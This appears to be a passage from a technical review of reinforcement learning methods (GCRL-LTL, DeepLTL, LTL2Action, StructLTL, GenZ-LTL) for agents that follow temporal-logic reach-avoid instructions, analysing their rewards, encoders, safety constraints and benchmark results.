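To choose a path through the automaton at the start of the episode, the planner needs an estimate of how hard each leg will be, including legs that start in zones the robot has not reached yet. V(s, g) covers only trips from the robot's current state, so Qiu and colleagues train another function, the goal value function, which takes the current state and two propositions and estimates the value of travelling from the first to the second. They train it on recorded trajectories. If the robot passed through white and later reached red, for example, training fits the "white to red" estimate, made from an earlier state, to the value of V(s, red) when the robot was in white.

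The weight of each transition in the automaton is the −log of this estimate. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the values, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product. For example, the planner prefers a path with values 0.75 and 0.8 (product 0.60, total weight 0.51) to one with values 0.9 and 0.6 (product 0.54, total weight 0.62).

Qiu and colleagues justify the weights by noting that as γ approaches 1, the value of a leg approaches the probability of completing it, and the planner picks the path most likely to succeed. At γ = 0.998, the weight also depends on how many steps the leg takes. If the policy always arrives, a leg of k steps has a weight of about 0.002k, and the planner minimises the total number of steps.

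For each accepting state that lies on a cycle, the planner uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the lowest-weight path to the state and the lowest-weight cycle back to it. The total weight is the weight of the path plus five times the weight of the cycle, where five repetitions stand in for infinitely many. The planner selects the option with the lowest total weight and does not update it during the episode. Qiu and colleagues mention replanning at regular intervals as a possible improvement.

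The avoid conditions do not affect the weights, so a transition labelled "reach yellow" has the same weight whether or not the robot must avoid blue on the way. For example, the instruction might be ¬blue U (green ∨ yellow), with green 100 steps away behind a blue zone and yellow 150 steps away across open ground. The weights are about 0.2 for green and 0.3 for yellow, so the planner sends the robot to green, and the run-time rule has to steer it around blue. Jackermeier and Abate later built a layout of this kind in which GCRL-LTL usually fails.

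The planner handles physical obstacles much better than forbidden zones. Qiu and colleagues tested it with a simulated four-legged robot in a building of 16 rooms, two of which contain obstacles. The tasks specify sequences of rooms and often offer a choice between two, but they forbid nothing. When the robot followed random paths through the automaton instead of planned ones, its success rate fell from 97 to 72 per cent on the simplest task and from 87 to 53 per cent on a route with eight stages. An obstacle delays the robot during training, which lowers the learned values of routes through it, whereas crossing a forbidden zone carries no penalty in training and leaves the values unchanged. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the planner does not consider the agent's ability to stay safe before it reaches a subgoal.

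### The original avoidance experiments

The main test in ZoneEnv used instructions of the form ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)), with random colours in each episode. GCRL-LTL succeeded in 95.8 per cent of 1,000 episodes and LTL2Action in 93.4 per cent. LTL2Action had trained on instructions from the same family, whereas GCRL-LTL had trained only on single colours, so matching it is a good result for a policy that never trained to avoid anything. The small lead is less informative, because 95.8 per cent was the best result among the six thresholds compared, and four of the others gave success rates below 93.4 per cent.

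A harder form, F(a ∧ X(¬b U c)) ∧ G ¬d, bans one colour throughout and another in the second stage. On this form, GCRL-LTL succeeded in 92.8 per cent of episodes and LTL2Action in 34.2 per cent. A different threshold is unlikely to remove a gap this large. But LTL2Action had not trained on formulas of this form, so the gap may reflect its difficulty with unfamiliar formulas more than how well either agent avoids forbidden zones.

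These results are success rates, so a robot that crosses a forbidden zone and one that circles it until time runs out both count as failures. Guo and colleagues later counted these two outcomes separately. Qiu and colleagues also did not include a run without the rule in their threshold comparison, so the success rates do not show how many violations the rule prevented.

Some example trajectories give more direct evidence. Qiu and colleagues ran two instructions from the same starting layout. Both send the robot to black and then to red, but one also forbids yellow on the way to red. Given that instruction, the robot took extra steps to go around a yellow zone. From another starting layout, the trajectories for the two instructions were identical because the additional forbidden zones were far from the robot's route. In that layout, the robot would have obeyed the extra avoid clause even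 if the program had ignored it.

The rule also limits which avoid clauses GCRL-LTL can handle. Every proposition in the formula must be a goal the policy can pursue, because otherwise there is no V(s, g) to compare with the threshold. For example, an instruction to avoid a room while an alarm is sounding depends on a signal the agent cannot control, and Qiu and colleagues list such signals as unsupported. They also describe a reverse rule for conditions that require the agent to stay inside a region. If V for that region falls below a threshold, the agent takes the action that leads back towards it. They did not test this rule because their navigation benchmarks do not support it.

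## Training one policy on whole reach-avoid sequences

Unlike GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL trains its policy to avoid states as well as reach them. The policy receives a whole reach-avoid sequence along with its observations, and loses reward if it enters the current step's avoid set.

Jackermeier and Abate train this policy without using any formulas. At the start of each episode, the training program generates a random sequence of n steps, (A⁺₁, A⁻₁), …, (A⁺ₙ, A⁻ₙ), and sets a counter i to 1. It then checks the assignment at every time step:

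- If the assignment is in A⁺ᵢ, the program adds 1 to i. If that was the last step, the agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends.
- If the assignment is in A⁻ᵢ, the agent gets a reward of −1 and the episode ends.
- Otherwise, the reward is 0 and the episode continues.

For example, the sequence might be "reach green while avoiding blue, then reach yellow while avoiding magenta". The robot can cross magenta without penalty on its way to green, but touching magenta after that gives a reward of −1. Reaching green gives no reward by itself.

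With random training sequences, the designer doesn't have to guess which formulas people will write later. LTL2Action, by contrast, needs training formulas, and its performance got worse when Jackermeier and Abate tried more complex ones.

The drawback is that training cannot distinguish violations from deviations. A random sequence isn't derived from a formula, so nothing determines whether the agent could still have succeeded after entering an avoid set, and every entry earns the same −1. The policy learns to stay out of any avoid set it is given, so the planner has to choose the sets correctly.

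The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. PPO also trains a value function for sequences, which the planner later uses to choose between paths. Training takes 15 million time steps in each environment.

### The curriculum

An untrained agent almost never completes a three-step sequence by chance, so it would rarely receive a positive reward. Jackermeier and Abate therefore start with easy sequences and move to harder ones when the policy does well enough. In LetterWorld, the policy must complete 95 per cent of the first-stage sequences before it advances.

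| LetterWorld stage | Steps in the sequence | Assignments in each reach set | Assignments in each avoid set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| 4 | 3 | up to 2 | up to 3 |

The ZoneEnv curriculum begins with sequences of one or two steps and empty avoid sets, so the robot learns to drive to zones before it learns to stay out of them. The curriculum then adds avoid sets, followed by larger sets and tasks that require the robot to stay in a zone. In FlatWorld, the first stage mixes sequences with and without avoid sets. When the policy completes 80 per cent of these sequences, the sets grow to two assignments.

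To measure the effect of the curriculum, Jackermeier and Abate also trained a policy in LetterWorld on random three-step sequences from the start. The policy trained with the curriculum needed fewer time steps to learn, and its results varied less between training runs. They compared discounted returns, which combine speed, success and failure, so the experiment does not show whether the curriculum affects avoidance in particular.

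The policy can handle sequences longer than those it trained on. On LetterWorld tasks with six steps, each with one letter to avoid, it succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes. There is less evidence about larger avoid sets. DeepLTL's lower success rate on the task with five forbidden letters may be partly due to the size of the avoid set, since the training curriculum stops at three letters, but that task is hard for any agent. Avoid sets of more than three letters can easily arise, because an instruction to visit five letters in any order puts four of them in the first step's avoid set.

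### How the network encodes a sequence

Reach and avoid sets vary in size, and the order of their members has no meaning. The network therefore has to give the same result for {{blue}, {green}} and {{green}, {blue}}. DeepLTL uses an architecture called DeepSets, which encodes a set A as

e(A) = ρ( Σ φ(α) ), summing over every assignment α in A.

Here φ maps each assignment to a learned vector of 16 numbers (32 in LetterWorld), and ρ is a small neural network that processes the sum of these vectors. The order of the assignments in A does not affect e(A), because the sum is the same in any order.

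For each step, the program joins the vectors for the reach set and avoid set end to end. Each vector's position marks its assignments as ones to reach or ones to avoid. A recurrent network then processes the steps one at a time, updating a running summary after each. Jackermeier and Abate feed in the steps in reverse order, so the current step comes last, because the early steps matter most for the next action. The policy network receives the final summary along with the encoded observations.

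They also tried replacing the recurrent network with a small Transformer, which processes all the steps together and learns which ones to relate to each other. The Transformer did worse on all six ZoneEnv tasks, despite having more than five times as many parameters. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| F (green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)) ∧ F magenta | 0.78 | 0.92 |
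| F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)) | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| F (blue ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F magenta | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green) | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)) | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ((green ∨ blue) → (¬yellow U magenta)) U yellow | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The gap is smallest, at three percentage points, on the only task with nothing to avoid. This suggests that the Transformer was worse at avoiding zones in particular, but the success rates don't separate violations from episodes that ran out of time. Jackermeier and Abate attribute the result to the short sequences, usually 2 to 15 steps, which they expected a simple recurrent network to handle.

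In DeepLTL's encoder, φ treats each assignment as a separate item. The vectors for {blue} and {blue, green} start training unrelated, although an agent told to avoid blue must avoid both, so the network has to learn about each combination from experience. This matters little in ZoneEnv, which has only five possible assignments, but becomes a problem when many propositions can be true together.

### The price of a violation

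The −1 makes violations costly, but a policy can still earn more by risking one. Suppose the robot has to reach yellow while avoiding blue. A shortcut takes 100 steps, but with probability p the robot touches blue at step 50. A detour takes 200 steps and is completely safe. With γ = 0.998, the expected returns are:

- shortcut: (1 − p)γ¹⁰⁰ − pγ⁵⁰ = 0.8186(1 − p) − 0.9047p = 0.8186 − 1.7233p
- detour: γ²⁰⁰ = 0.6701

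The shortcut has the higher return if 0.8186 − 1.7233p > 0.6701, which means p must be below 0.1485 / 1.7233, or about 8.6 per cent. A policy that maximises the training reward would therefore take the shortcut even if it led to a violation one time in twenty.

Changing the assumptions changes this threshold.

| Setting | Violation risk below which the shortcut pays |
|---|---|
| DeepLTL's reward, γ = 0.998 | 8.6% |
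| No penalty for a violation | 18.1% |
| Penalty of 10 instead of 1 | 1.5% |
| γ = 0.9998 | 1.0% |
| 300 more steps of work after reaching yellow | 6.0% |

The penalty of 1 roughly halves the risk worth taking, and a larger penalty reduces it further, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A discount factor closer to 1 also reduces this risk, because the robot loses less by arriving late. The last row shows an effect of training on whole sequences. When more work remains after yellow, the final reward is further away and worth less now, while the discounted penalty for a violation at step 50 stays the same. The robot should therefore be more careful on the first step of a long sequence than on a single-step task.

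If the shortcut is too risky and no safer route exists, the agent does best by standing still. Standing still until time runs out earns 0, whereas the shortcut has a negative expected return if p is above 47.5 per cent. An untrained robot that often enters forbidden zones by accident could learn to stay still for the same reason, which is an argument for starting the ZoneEnv curriculum with empty avoid sets.

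These figures describe the best policy for the training reward, not the measured behaviour of DeepLTL's robot. A route's actual risk depends partly on randomness in the policy. During training, the program draws each action from a probability distribution that the network outputs, so a robot that passes close to a zone may swerve into it. For the tests in ZoneEnv, Jackermeier and Abate usually remove this randomness by taking the mean of the distribution. In LetterWorld and FlatWorld they still draw actions at random, so if the policy gives a forbidden move a small probability, the agent will sometimes make it.

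With eventual discounting, arriving late would not reduce the reward in this example, so both routes would earn the same reward for success and the detour would be better for any p above zero. More generally, Jackermeier and Abate prove that if a policy maximises the eventually discounted reward, its probability of satisfying the instruction falls short of the best possible by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest expected number of visits to accepting states in failed episodes. For ¬blue U yellow, a failed episode never visits the accepting state, so the shortfall is zero.

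The paper describes how to add this to DeepLTL but leaves the experiment to future work. Each step of a sequence would need an extra flag showing whether that step leads to an accepting state. Training would also require a distribution of formulas to draw sequences from, so it would lose the advantage of needing no formulas.

### Encoding the whole formula

LTL2Action has no avoid sets, because its policy receives the whole remaining formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues rewrite "until" formulas with the rule

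prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)),

where σ is the current assignment and prog is the rewriting function. For ¬blue U yellow, entering yellow turns the formula into "true", entering blue turns it into "false", and bare ground leaves it unchanged. The agent gets 1 for "true" and −1 for "false", and the episode ends in either case.

This −1 applies only to violations. In the earlier example ¬b U (a ∧ (¬d U c)), stepping on d after a is only a deviation, so it delays the agent but brings no direct penalty. DeepLTL's training would give −1 for the same move if d were in the avoid set.

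LTL2Action represents the formula as a tree, with an operator at each branching point and propositions at the ends. A graph neural network then passes information along the branches in rounds, and after the last round the vector at the root encodes the whole formula. The network uses different weights for the left and right sides of an operator, because ¬blue U yellow and yellow U ¬blue mean different things.

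In a nested instruction, each later step is two levels deeper in the tree. Jackermeier and colleagues run LTL2Action with eight rounds of message passing, which is enough for information from about four steps to reach the root. The current avoid clause is close to the root, so its information always arrives. Later clauses move closer to the root as the agent completes earlier steps.

Vaezipoor and colleagues also trained networks that read the formula as a string of symbols. On avoidance tasks like those in training, the graph network averaged a total reward of 0.98 and a recurrent network averaged 0.97. On formulas deeper than those in training, the graph network still averaged 0.98, but the recurrent network fell to 0.40. In this test, the tree structure helped the agent apply what it had learned to longer instructions.

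The graph network still has to learn what "until" means while the policy learns to move. Vaezipoor and colleagues make this easier by first training the network in an artificial environment with a single state, where each action makes one proposition true and the agent has to satisfy formulas in as few actions as possible. The network learns which propositions help and which are harmful before training moves to a grid or a robot, and this speeds up the later training.

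Rewriting alone cannot support tasks that never end. The formula G F red stays the same after rewriting, whether or not the agent keeps visiting red, so it never becomes "true" and never produces a positive reward. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) solves this by tracking two formulas. The main formula describes what remains, and the second tracks the current round of a recurring task. For G F red, the second formula is F red. Each time the agent reaches red, this formula becomes true, the automaton signals acceptance, and the formula resets.

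The two formulas label a state of a Büchi automaton, and the policy receives an encoding of the label. The program can construct each state when the agent first reaches it, whereas DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list every accepting path. Abate and colleagues argue that this restricts DeepLTL to relatively simple tasks. Their method keeps an avoid clause such as G ¬yellow inside the main formula, because rewriting leaves the clause unchanged until the agent enters yellow. The policy therefore again has to learn from the formula what to avoid, instead of receiving a separate avoid set.

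### Encoding the whole automaton

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAD-embeddings, which give the policy an encoding of the task's whole automaton. The automata are deterministic and finite, and accept as soon as they reach an accepting state. They cannot represent tasks that continue forever, but they can represent some tasks that LTL cannot, such as toggling a switch an even number of times.

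A task can consist of several automata that must all accept, which keeps the input small. An instruction to visit ten places in any order needs 1,024 states as one automaton, but only 20 as ten two-state automata. A graph neural network encodes each automaton and combines the results into one vector of 32 numbers.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues observe that any path through an automaton is a series of reach-avoid problems, and they use this to generate training data. They build "reach-avoid derived" (RAD) automata by starting with an automaton for a random reach-avoid sequence and randomly changing some of its transitions. The changes can add shortcuts and ways back from mistakes, so the encoder also trains on automata that can sometimes still accept after the agent leaves the intended path. As in LTL2Action, the agent gets −1 only when one of the automata reaches a state from which it can never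 accept.

The encoder also trains in a one-state environment first. LetterWorld agents that used this pretrained encoder, and kept it fixed during later training, satisfied over 95 per cent of the random tasks on average. Agents without the pretraining barely learned. They had some success on tasks with no permanent failure but did poorly on tasks that a single mistake could ruin, so pretraining seems especially important for avoid clauses.

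Compressing an automaton into 32 numbers can lose details. If two tasks differ only in one forbidden letter and receive the same vector, the policy cannot obey both. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a new way to train the encoder to address this problem. In tests on random automata, including some with 11 to 20 states when training had used at most ten, no two different automata received the same vector. The policy also learned better than with the original encoder. Distinct vectors make it possible to obey every avoid clause, but the policy still has to learn how each difference should affect its movements.

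### Boolean formulas for reach and avoid conditions

The structured representations keep DeepLTL's sequences but replace the lists of assignments with short Boolean formulas such as blue ∧ ¬yellow. A network that has learned to represent "blue" and "not yellow" can then interpret combinations that did not appear in its training.

In an early version, Jackermeier and colleagues represented each formula as a tree, encoded it with a graph network, and combined the steps with a recurrent network. They tested it on a chessboard where the agent is a white king and the propositions are five black pieces. A proposition is true on every square that its piece occupies or attacks, so several are often true at once. As the number of pieces to avoid rose from one to five, every method's success rate fell, but theirs remained higher than DeepLTL's. They also tested DeepLTL with a Transformer that could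 in principle learn how the assignments relate to each other, but this version did worse than the original.

StructLTL, the version from February 2026, uses an encoder that follows the structure of the formulas. Every formula is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of propositions or negated propositions joined by "and". Jackermeier and colleagues encode it in three stages:

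1. Each proposition has a learned vector. If the formula negates it, the vector passes through an extra learned layer.
2. The network adds the vectors within each alternative and processes the sum.
3. It adds the results for all the alternatives and processes the sum again.

The avoid formula describes what must stay false, so "avoid blue or magenta" is written blue ∨ magenta. The planner can split a reach formula containing "or" into separate sequences, but it cannot split this avoid formula because the agent has to avoid both colours at once. Accordingly, in the later ZoneEnv stages of the curriculum, the reach formulas are mostly single colours, while the avoid formulas also contain "or".

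These formulas depend on a correct list of the assignments that can occur. Suppose an instruction forbids carrying a crate and a vase together, but the list wrongly omits that combination. The avoid formula then does not have to cover it, so the policy may get no signal to avoid it.

StructLTL uses an attention mechanism to combine the steps of a sequence. It starts with the reach and avoid formulas of the current step, then adds information from the whole sequence according to learned weights. So the current avoid formula feeds directly into the policy, while later ones affect the policy only through these weights. A fixed penalty also reduces the weight of later steps. If the learned scores are equal, the second step gets 61 per cent of the weight of the first in ZoneEnv, but less than 1 per cent in the warehouse, where the penalty is ten times as large.

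An agent that sees later steps can learn to avoid things that no avoid set contains. In the altered ZoneEnv, where entering purple removes all green zones, an agent with the sequence "reach red, then reach green" should stay out of purple on its way to red. An agent that receives only "reach red" has no reason to avoid purple.

StructLTL uses the same rewards as DeepLTL, with 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for making the current avoid formula true. Its discount factor is also 0.998, so the shortcut calculation applies to it too. The methods differ in their policies' inputs and in which events they penalise.

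| Method | Input to the policy | Event that earns −1 in training |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the remaining formula | the formula becomes false |
| RAD-embeddings | the whole automaton | the automaton can no longer accept |
| DeepLTL | sets of assignments to reach and avoid at each step | the agent enters the current avoid set |
| StructLTL | Boolean formulas to reach and avoid at each step | the agent makes the current avoid formula true |

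StructLTL's curriculum has seven stages and uses sequences of at most two reach-avoid steps. In ZoneEnv, avoid formulas first appear in the third stage, where every step has one. In the final stage, each step of a reach-avoid sequence has an avoid formula with probability 0.7, so the policy also trains on moving without restrictions. One fifth of the final-stage sequences require the robot to stay somewhere for 60 time steps.

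Jackermeier and colleagues tested the main parts of the design by replacing them one at a time, with ten training runs for each version:

- **Formula encoder, in the warehouse.** A recurrent network that read formulas symbol by symbol had some success, but did worse as the formulas became more complex. A graph network, the type of encoder in the early version, learned quickly at first and then became unstable. The three-stage encoder did best.
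- **Attention, in the altered ZoneEnv.** A policy that received only the current step learned quickly, then stopped improving. A recurrent network did better and attention did best.
- **Curriculum, in the warehouse.** Training only on sequences from the final stage also produced a successful policy, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate.

StructLTL's attention result may be consistent with DeepLTL's, even though the recurrent network beat the Transformer there. StructLTL's mechanism is simpler than a full Transformer and builds in the assumption that the current step matters most. DeepLTL's recurrent network has a similar assumption built in because it reads the current step last.

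Another experiment tested whether StructLTL can handle new combinations of propositions. StructLTL and DeepLTL were trained on conjunctions of at most two propositions, then tested on tasks with conjunctions of three, such as carrying a crate and a vase in region A. Depending on the task, StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of episodes and DeepLTL in 4 to 78 per cent. The new combinations were all goals to reach, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well either policy avoids unseen combinations.

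The component tests all measured average success across tasks, and none varied StructLTL's narrower avoid condition, which covers only dead ends and earlier states on the path. The tests therefore don't show how much of StructLTL's advantage over DeepLTL comes from encoding avoid conditions better and how much comes from having fewer of them to obey.

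## Training on one subgoal at a time with avoidance as a constraint

Under DeepLTL's penalty, a policy can still expect more reward from taking some risks of violating avoidance. GenZ-LTL is meant to rule out those risks by making avoidance a constraint that the policy must satisfy, even if it earns less reward. Its policy also receives less of the instruction than DeepLTL's does. It gets one assignment to reach and one avoid set, with nothing about later steps.

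For training, Guo and colleagues list every possible subgoal by pairing each assignment to reach with every compatible avoid set. Four colours that never overlap give 4 × 2³ = 32 subgoals, not counting bare ground, and LetterWorld's 12 letters give 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576. The program draws one subgoal at random, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing it and 0 at all other times. After a success, the episode continues with a newly drawn subgoal that the agent's current assignment neither completes nor violates. Entering the avoid set ends the episode.

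Training uses no curriculum, and Jackermeier and colleagues remark that single subgoals do not naturally allow a gradual increase in difficulty. It takes 15 million time steps, the same as for DeepLTL. Although this approach makes the agent myopic, it reduces a ten-step instruction to ten subgoals of a familiar kind, whereas a ten-step sequence is longer than any DeepLTL trained on.

### The safety value

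At each time step, the program computes a safety signal h, which is +1 if the current assignment is in the avoid set and −1 otherwise. The safety value V_h(s, σ) is the largest h that the agent will meet if it starts in state s with subgoal σ and follows its policy:

V_h(s, σ) = max over t of h(s_t, σ).

V_h is −1 if the policy will stay out of the avoid set and +1 if it will enter the set at any point, however briefly.

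GCRL-LTL lacked V_h. Its rule could turn a robot away from its subgoal, a yellow zone straight ahead, because a blue zone further on, which it had to avoid, was easy to enter. V_h is −1 in that position because the robot will reach yellow before blue.

The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that determines the states from which a system can remain safe. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a constraint for agents that also pursue a reward. Earlier methods limited the expected total cost of a trajectory. Yu and colleagues object that this averages out danger, whereas a car must keep its distance at every moment. They also distinguish safe states from feasible ones. A state is feasible if at least one policy keeps V_h at or below zero from there on. If a fast car is just behind an obstacle and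 can no longer stop in time, its state is safe because it has not hit anything yet, but infeasible because it will.

GenZ-LTL's objective treats feasible and infeasible starting states differently. Writing V_r for the ordinary value function, it is to choose the policy that maximises

E[ V_r(s, σ) · 1(s is feasible) − V_h(s, σ) · 1(s is infeasible) ],

subject to V_h(s, σ) ≤ 0 for every feasible starting state s and every subgoal σ. Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if not. From a feasible state, the policy should collect as much reward as it can without ever entering the avoid set. From an infeasible state, reward no longer counts and the policy should only keep V_h as low as possible.

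Guo and colleagues describe the feasible states as those from which the agent can reach a goal safely, but the formula only requires that the agent can stay out of the avoid set. A robot surrounded by blue zones it must avoid is in a feasible state because it can stand still. Under the constraint it should stand still, so the episode ends in non-completion instead of a violation.

This strict constraint makes mistakes in the avoid set more harmful. In the worked example ¬b U (a ∧ (¬d U c)), letter d can end up in GenZ-LTL's avoid set after a, although reaching d is only a deviation. If d blocks every route to c, a sensible agent would step on d and look for a again, but an agent that obeys the constraint stays where it is until time runs out.

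### A penalty and a constraint on the same choice

A world with just a start, a goal and a forbidden state is enough to show the difference. The agent can choose between two actions at the start.

| Action | Reaches the goal | Enters the forbidden state | Stays at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| dash | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| creep | 10% | 0% | 90% |

DeepLTL gives a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a violation. Dashing causes a violation one time in twenty, so its expected value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Creeping never fails but takes ten moves on average. At LetterWorld's discount factor of 0.94, its value v satisfies v = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.94 × v, which gives about 0.65. The policy that maximises reward therefore dashes. A penalty above 6 would make creeping the better choice. But if the risk of dashing were 1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 34, so no single penalty suits every case.

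Under the constraint, dashing is not permitted because it can lead to h = 1, which makes its V_h equal to 1. Creeping has a V_h of −1, so it is allowed. The best permitted policy therefore creeps, for any discount factor and any risk above zero.

That conclusion depends on V_h being the worst possible outcome. Yu and colleagues assume a deterministic policy in a deterministic world, where each state leads to exactly one future, so the worst outcome is the only outcome. But GenZ-LTL's policy chooses its actions at random during training. Guo and colleagues fit the V_h network by squared error to the largest h in the rest of each recorded trajectory, so the network learns the average of these values. If the agent enters the avoid set with probability p, the average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

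For dashing, that comes to −0.90, which is below zero, so the learned V_h permits an action that the exact V_h rules out. Taken literally, the condition V_h ≤ 0 permits any risk up to 50 per cent. Setting h to 99 instead of 1 inside the avoid set would tighten the condition, because the average would then be 100p − 1 and the risk could be at most 1 per cent.

GenZ-LTL's agents violate their instructions far less often than half the time, so something else in the training must hold the risk down.

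### The state-dependent multiplier

Nobody knows in advance which states are feasible, so Guo and colleagues cannot optimise the objective directly. Following Yu and colleagues, they fold the constraint into a single score with a multiplier λ that is never negative:

V_r(s, σ) − λ(s, σ) · V_h(s, σ).

Training adjusts the policy to raise this score and adjusts λ to lower it. λ grows where V_h is positive, so avoidance counts for more relative to reward, and shrinks where V_h is negative, so the policy can put more weight on reaching the subgoal quickly. A separate network outputs λ for each state, so the weight can be high beside a forbidden zone and low on open ground. In infeasible states, V_h stays positive whatever the policy does, so λ would grow without limit. Yu and colleagues cap it at a large value, at which reward has almost no influence.

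If V_h is the average 2p − 1, the term −λV_h equals λ − 2λp. For a fixed λ, this is equivalent to an ordinary penalty of 2λ for entering the avoid set. In the three-state world, creeping scores higher than dashing once λ exceeds 3, which matches the penalty of 6 found above. The difference from DeepLTL is that the penalty is learned and varies from state to state. But nothing pushes λ up to 3 here, because dashing has an average V_h of −0.90, and a negative V_h lowers λ.

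Training also discourages violations by continuing an episode after each success but ending it when the agent enters an avoid set, so the agent loses every later reward. A robot that completes a subgoal every 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode collects a discounted total of about 3.9 at γ = 0.998. If returns run to the end of the episode, as in the paper's pseudocode, an early violation loses the robot nearly all of this total. When DeepLTL's robot commits a violation, it loses a single final reward and receives a penalty of 1. GenZ-LTL's longer episodes may explain some of its agent's caution, but no experiment has separated their effect from that of the multiplier.

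### Checking the recursion for V_h

The usual way to compute a safety value is from one state to the next. The worst h from now on is either the present one or the worst one from the next state s′ onwards, so V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}. This is correct but a poor rule for learning. For a robot circling on bare ground, it reads V = max{−1, V}, and every value from −1 upwards solves that. A network that started out with the belief that the circle was dangerous would never unlearn it. The standard remedy, which Yu and colleagues use, brings in the discount factor:

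V_h(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

Now −1 is the only solution for the circling robot. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same equation in *λ-Reachability* and explain that each update now shrinks the remaining error, so learning converges.

Evaluating individual actions in GenZ-LTL requires the difference between the two sides of this equation, (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)} − V_h(s). The formula printed in the paper, (1 − γ)h(s) + max{h(s), V_h(s′)}, omits the γ before the maximum and the final −V_h(s).

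Both omissions are probably misprints, since the corresponding formula for rewards, printed directly above, contains both terms. They would matter if the code shared them. Without the γ, the value of a state that remains in the avoid set would have to satisfy V = 0.002 + V, which has no solution. This case never arises in training, because entering the avoid set ends the episode. Without the −V_h(s), each step of a long safe stretch would produce a gap of −1.002 instead of the correct 0. Guo and colleagues add up these gaps with weights that shrink by about 5 per cent per step, so an action that changed nothing would score about −19.

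Even the correct equation changes what V_h means. If the policy is certain to enter the avoid set in k steps, the discounted V_h is 2γᵏ − 1, which falls below zero once k exceeds 346 in ZoneEnv or 11 in LetterWorld. In ZoneEnv, a violation that is certain to happen in 400 steps has a value of −0.10 and counts as safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some earlier discounted methods for changing the meaning of reachability like this, and proposes an equation that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe. The shift probably does little harm in ZoneEnv, since a robot hundreds of steps from a zone has time to turn away.

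### Merging the sensor readings

GenZ-LTL also changes what the policy observes. The ZoneEnv robot has a separate set of lidar readings for each colour. Once the subgoal is fixed, the names of the colours no longer matter, only which zones to reach and which to avoid. The program therefore passes on the readings for the target colour as "reach". It merges the readings for all the avoided colours into one set, "avoid", by taking the smallest distance along each beam. Suppose the robot must avoid blue and magenta and has only three beams:

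| | Beam 1 | Beam 2 | Beam 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to blue | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Distance to magenta | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Merged "avoid" reading | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

However many colours there are, the policy receives only two sets of readings, one for what to reach and one for what to avoid, plus the robot's own motion sensors. The program drops the readings for any other colour. The policy needs no separate description of the subgoal, because the two sets of readings already contain it. With ten colours, the plain bit encoding would require ten sets of readings and another 1,034 bits. In LetterWorld, the program replaces each letter on the grid with one of three values (reach, avoid or neutral).

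This lets the avoid clause affect the policy very directly. GenZ-LTL's network has one input for danger that works the same way for every colour, whereas DeepLTL's network has to learn that the symbol {blue} refers to certain lidar beams and that those beams indicate danger when {blue} is in the avoid set.

The reduction rests on two assumptions. The first is that the sensors for different propositions are interchangeable, up to a known transformation such as a rotation of the beams. Guo and colleagues note that propositions about speed and heading violate this assumption, because an agent trained on distances to coloured zones can't interpret "avoid going fast". The warehouse environment has the same problem, because carrying a vase is recorded as an inventory entry, which can't be merged with a distance. For sensors such as cameras, Guo and colleagues suggest a perception module that first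 labels each part of the image as something to reach or avoid. Whether the agent satisfies an avoid clause would then also depend on that module's accuracy.

The second assumption is that each reading only rises or only falls as a zone gets nearer, so that a simple operation can keep the reading for the nearest zone. For distances, that operation is the minimum. A sensor that gives higher values at close range would need the maximum, and no such operation would work for a sensor whose readings rise and then fall.

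Overlapping zones are harder to handle. If a beam meets blue at a distance of 2 and green at a distance of 3, the agent cannot tell from these distances whether the two zones overlap further on, so the two readings cannot be merged exactly into one for "reach a place that is both blue and green". Guo and colleagues let the agent learn such cases by trial and error. On four tasks of this kind, each with two colours to avoid, it succeeded more often and had fewer violations than DeepLTL.

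Merging also hides differences between avoided zones that could affect how to avoid them. If blue zones move and magenta ones stay put, the merged reading does not show which kind is ahead. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by the same group, includes cases like this. It provides 19 variants of the group's environments, including zones that move, temporarily overlap and then separate; camera images in place of lidar; and a robot arm with seven joints.

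### Tests with up to ten colours

Since the policy never receives colour names, it should handle new colours without further training. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding red, cyan, orange, purple, teal and lime zones to ZoneEnv. Each instruction had three steps, with two colours to avoid at each step.

| Colours | Success | Violation | Non-completion | Steps in successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
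| 4 | 96% | 2% | 2% | 307 |
| 6 | 94% | 2% | 4% | 315 |
| 8 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 313 |
| 10 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 323 |

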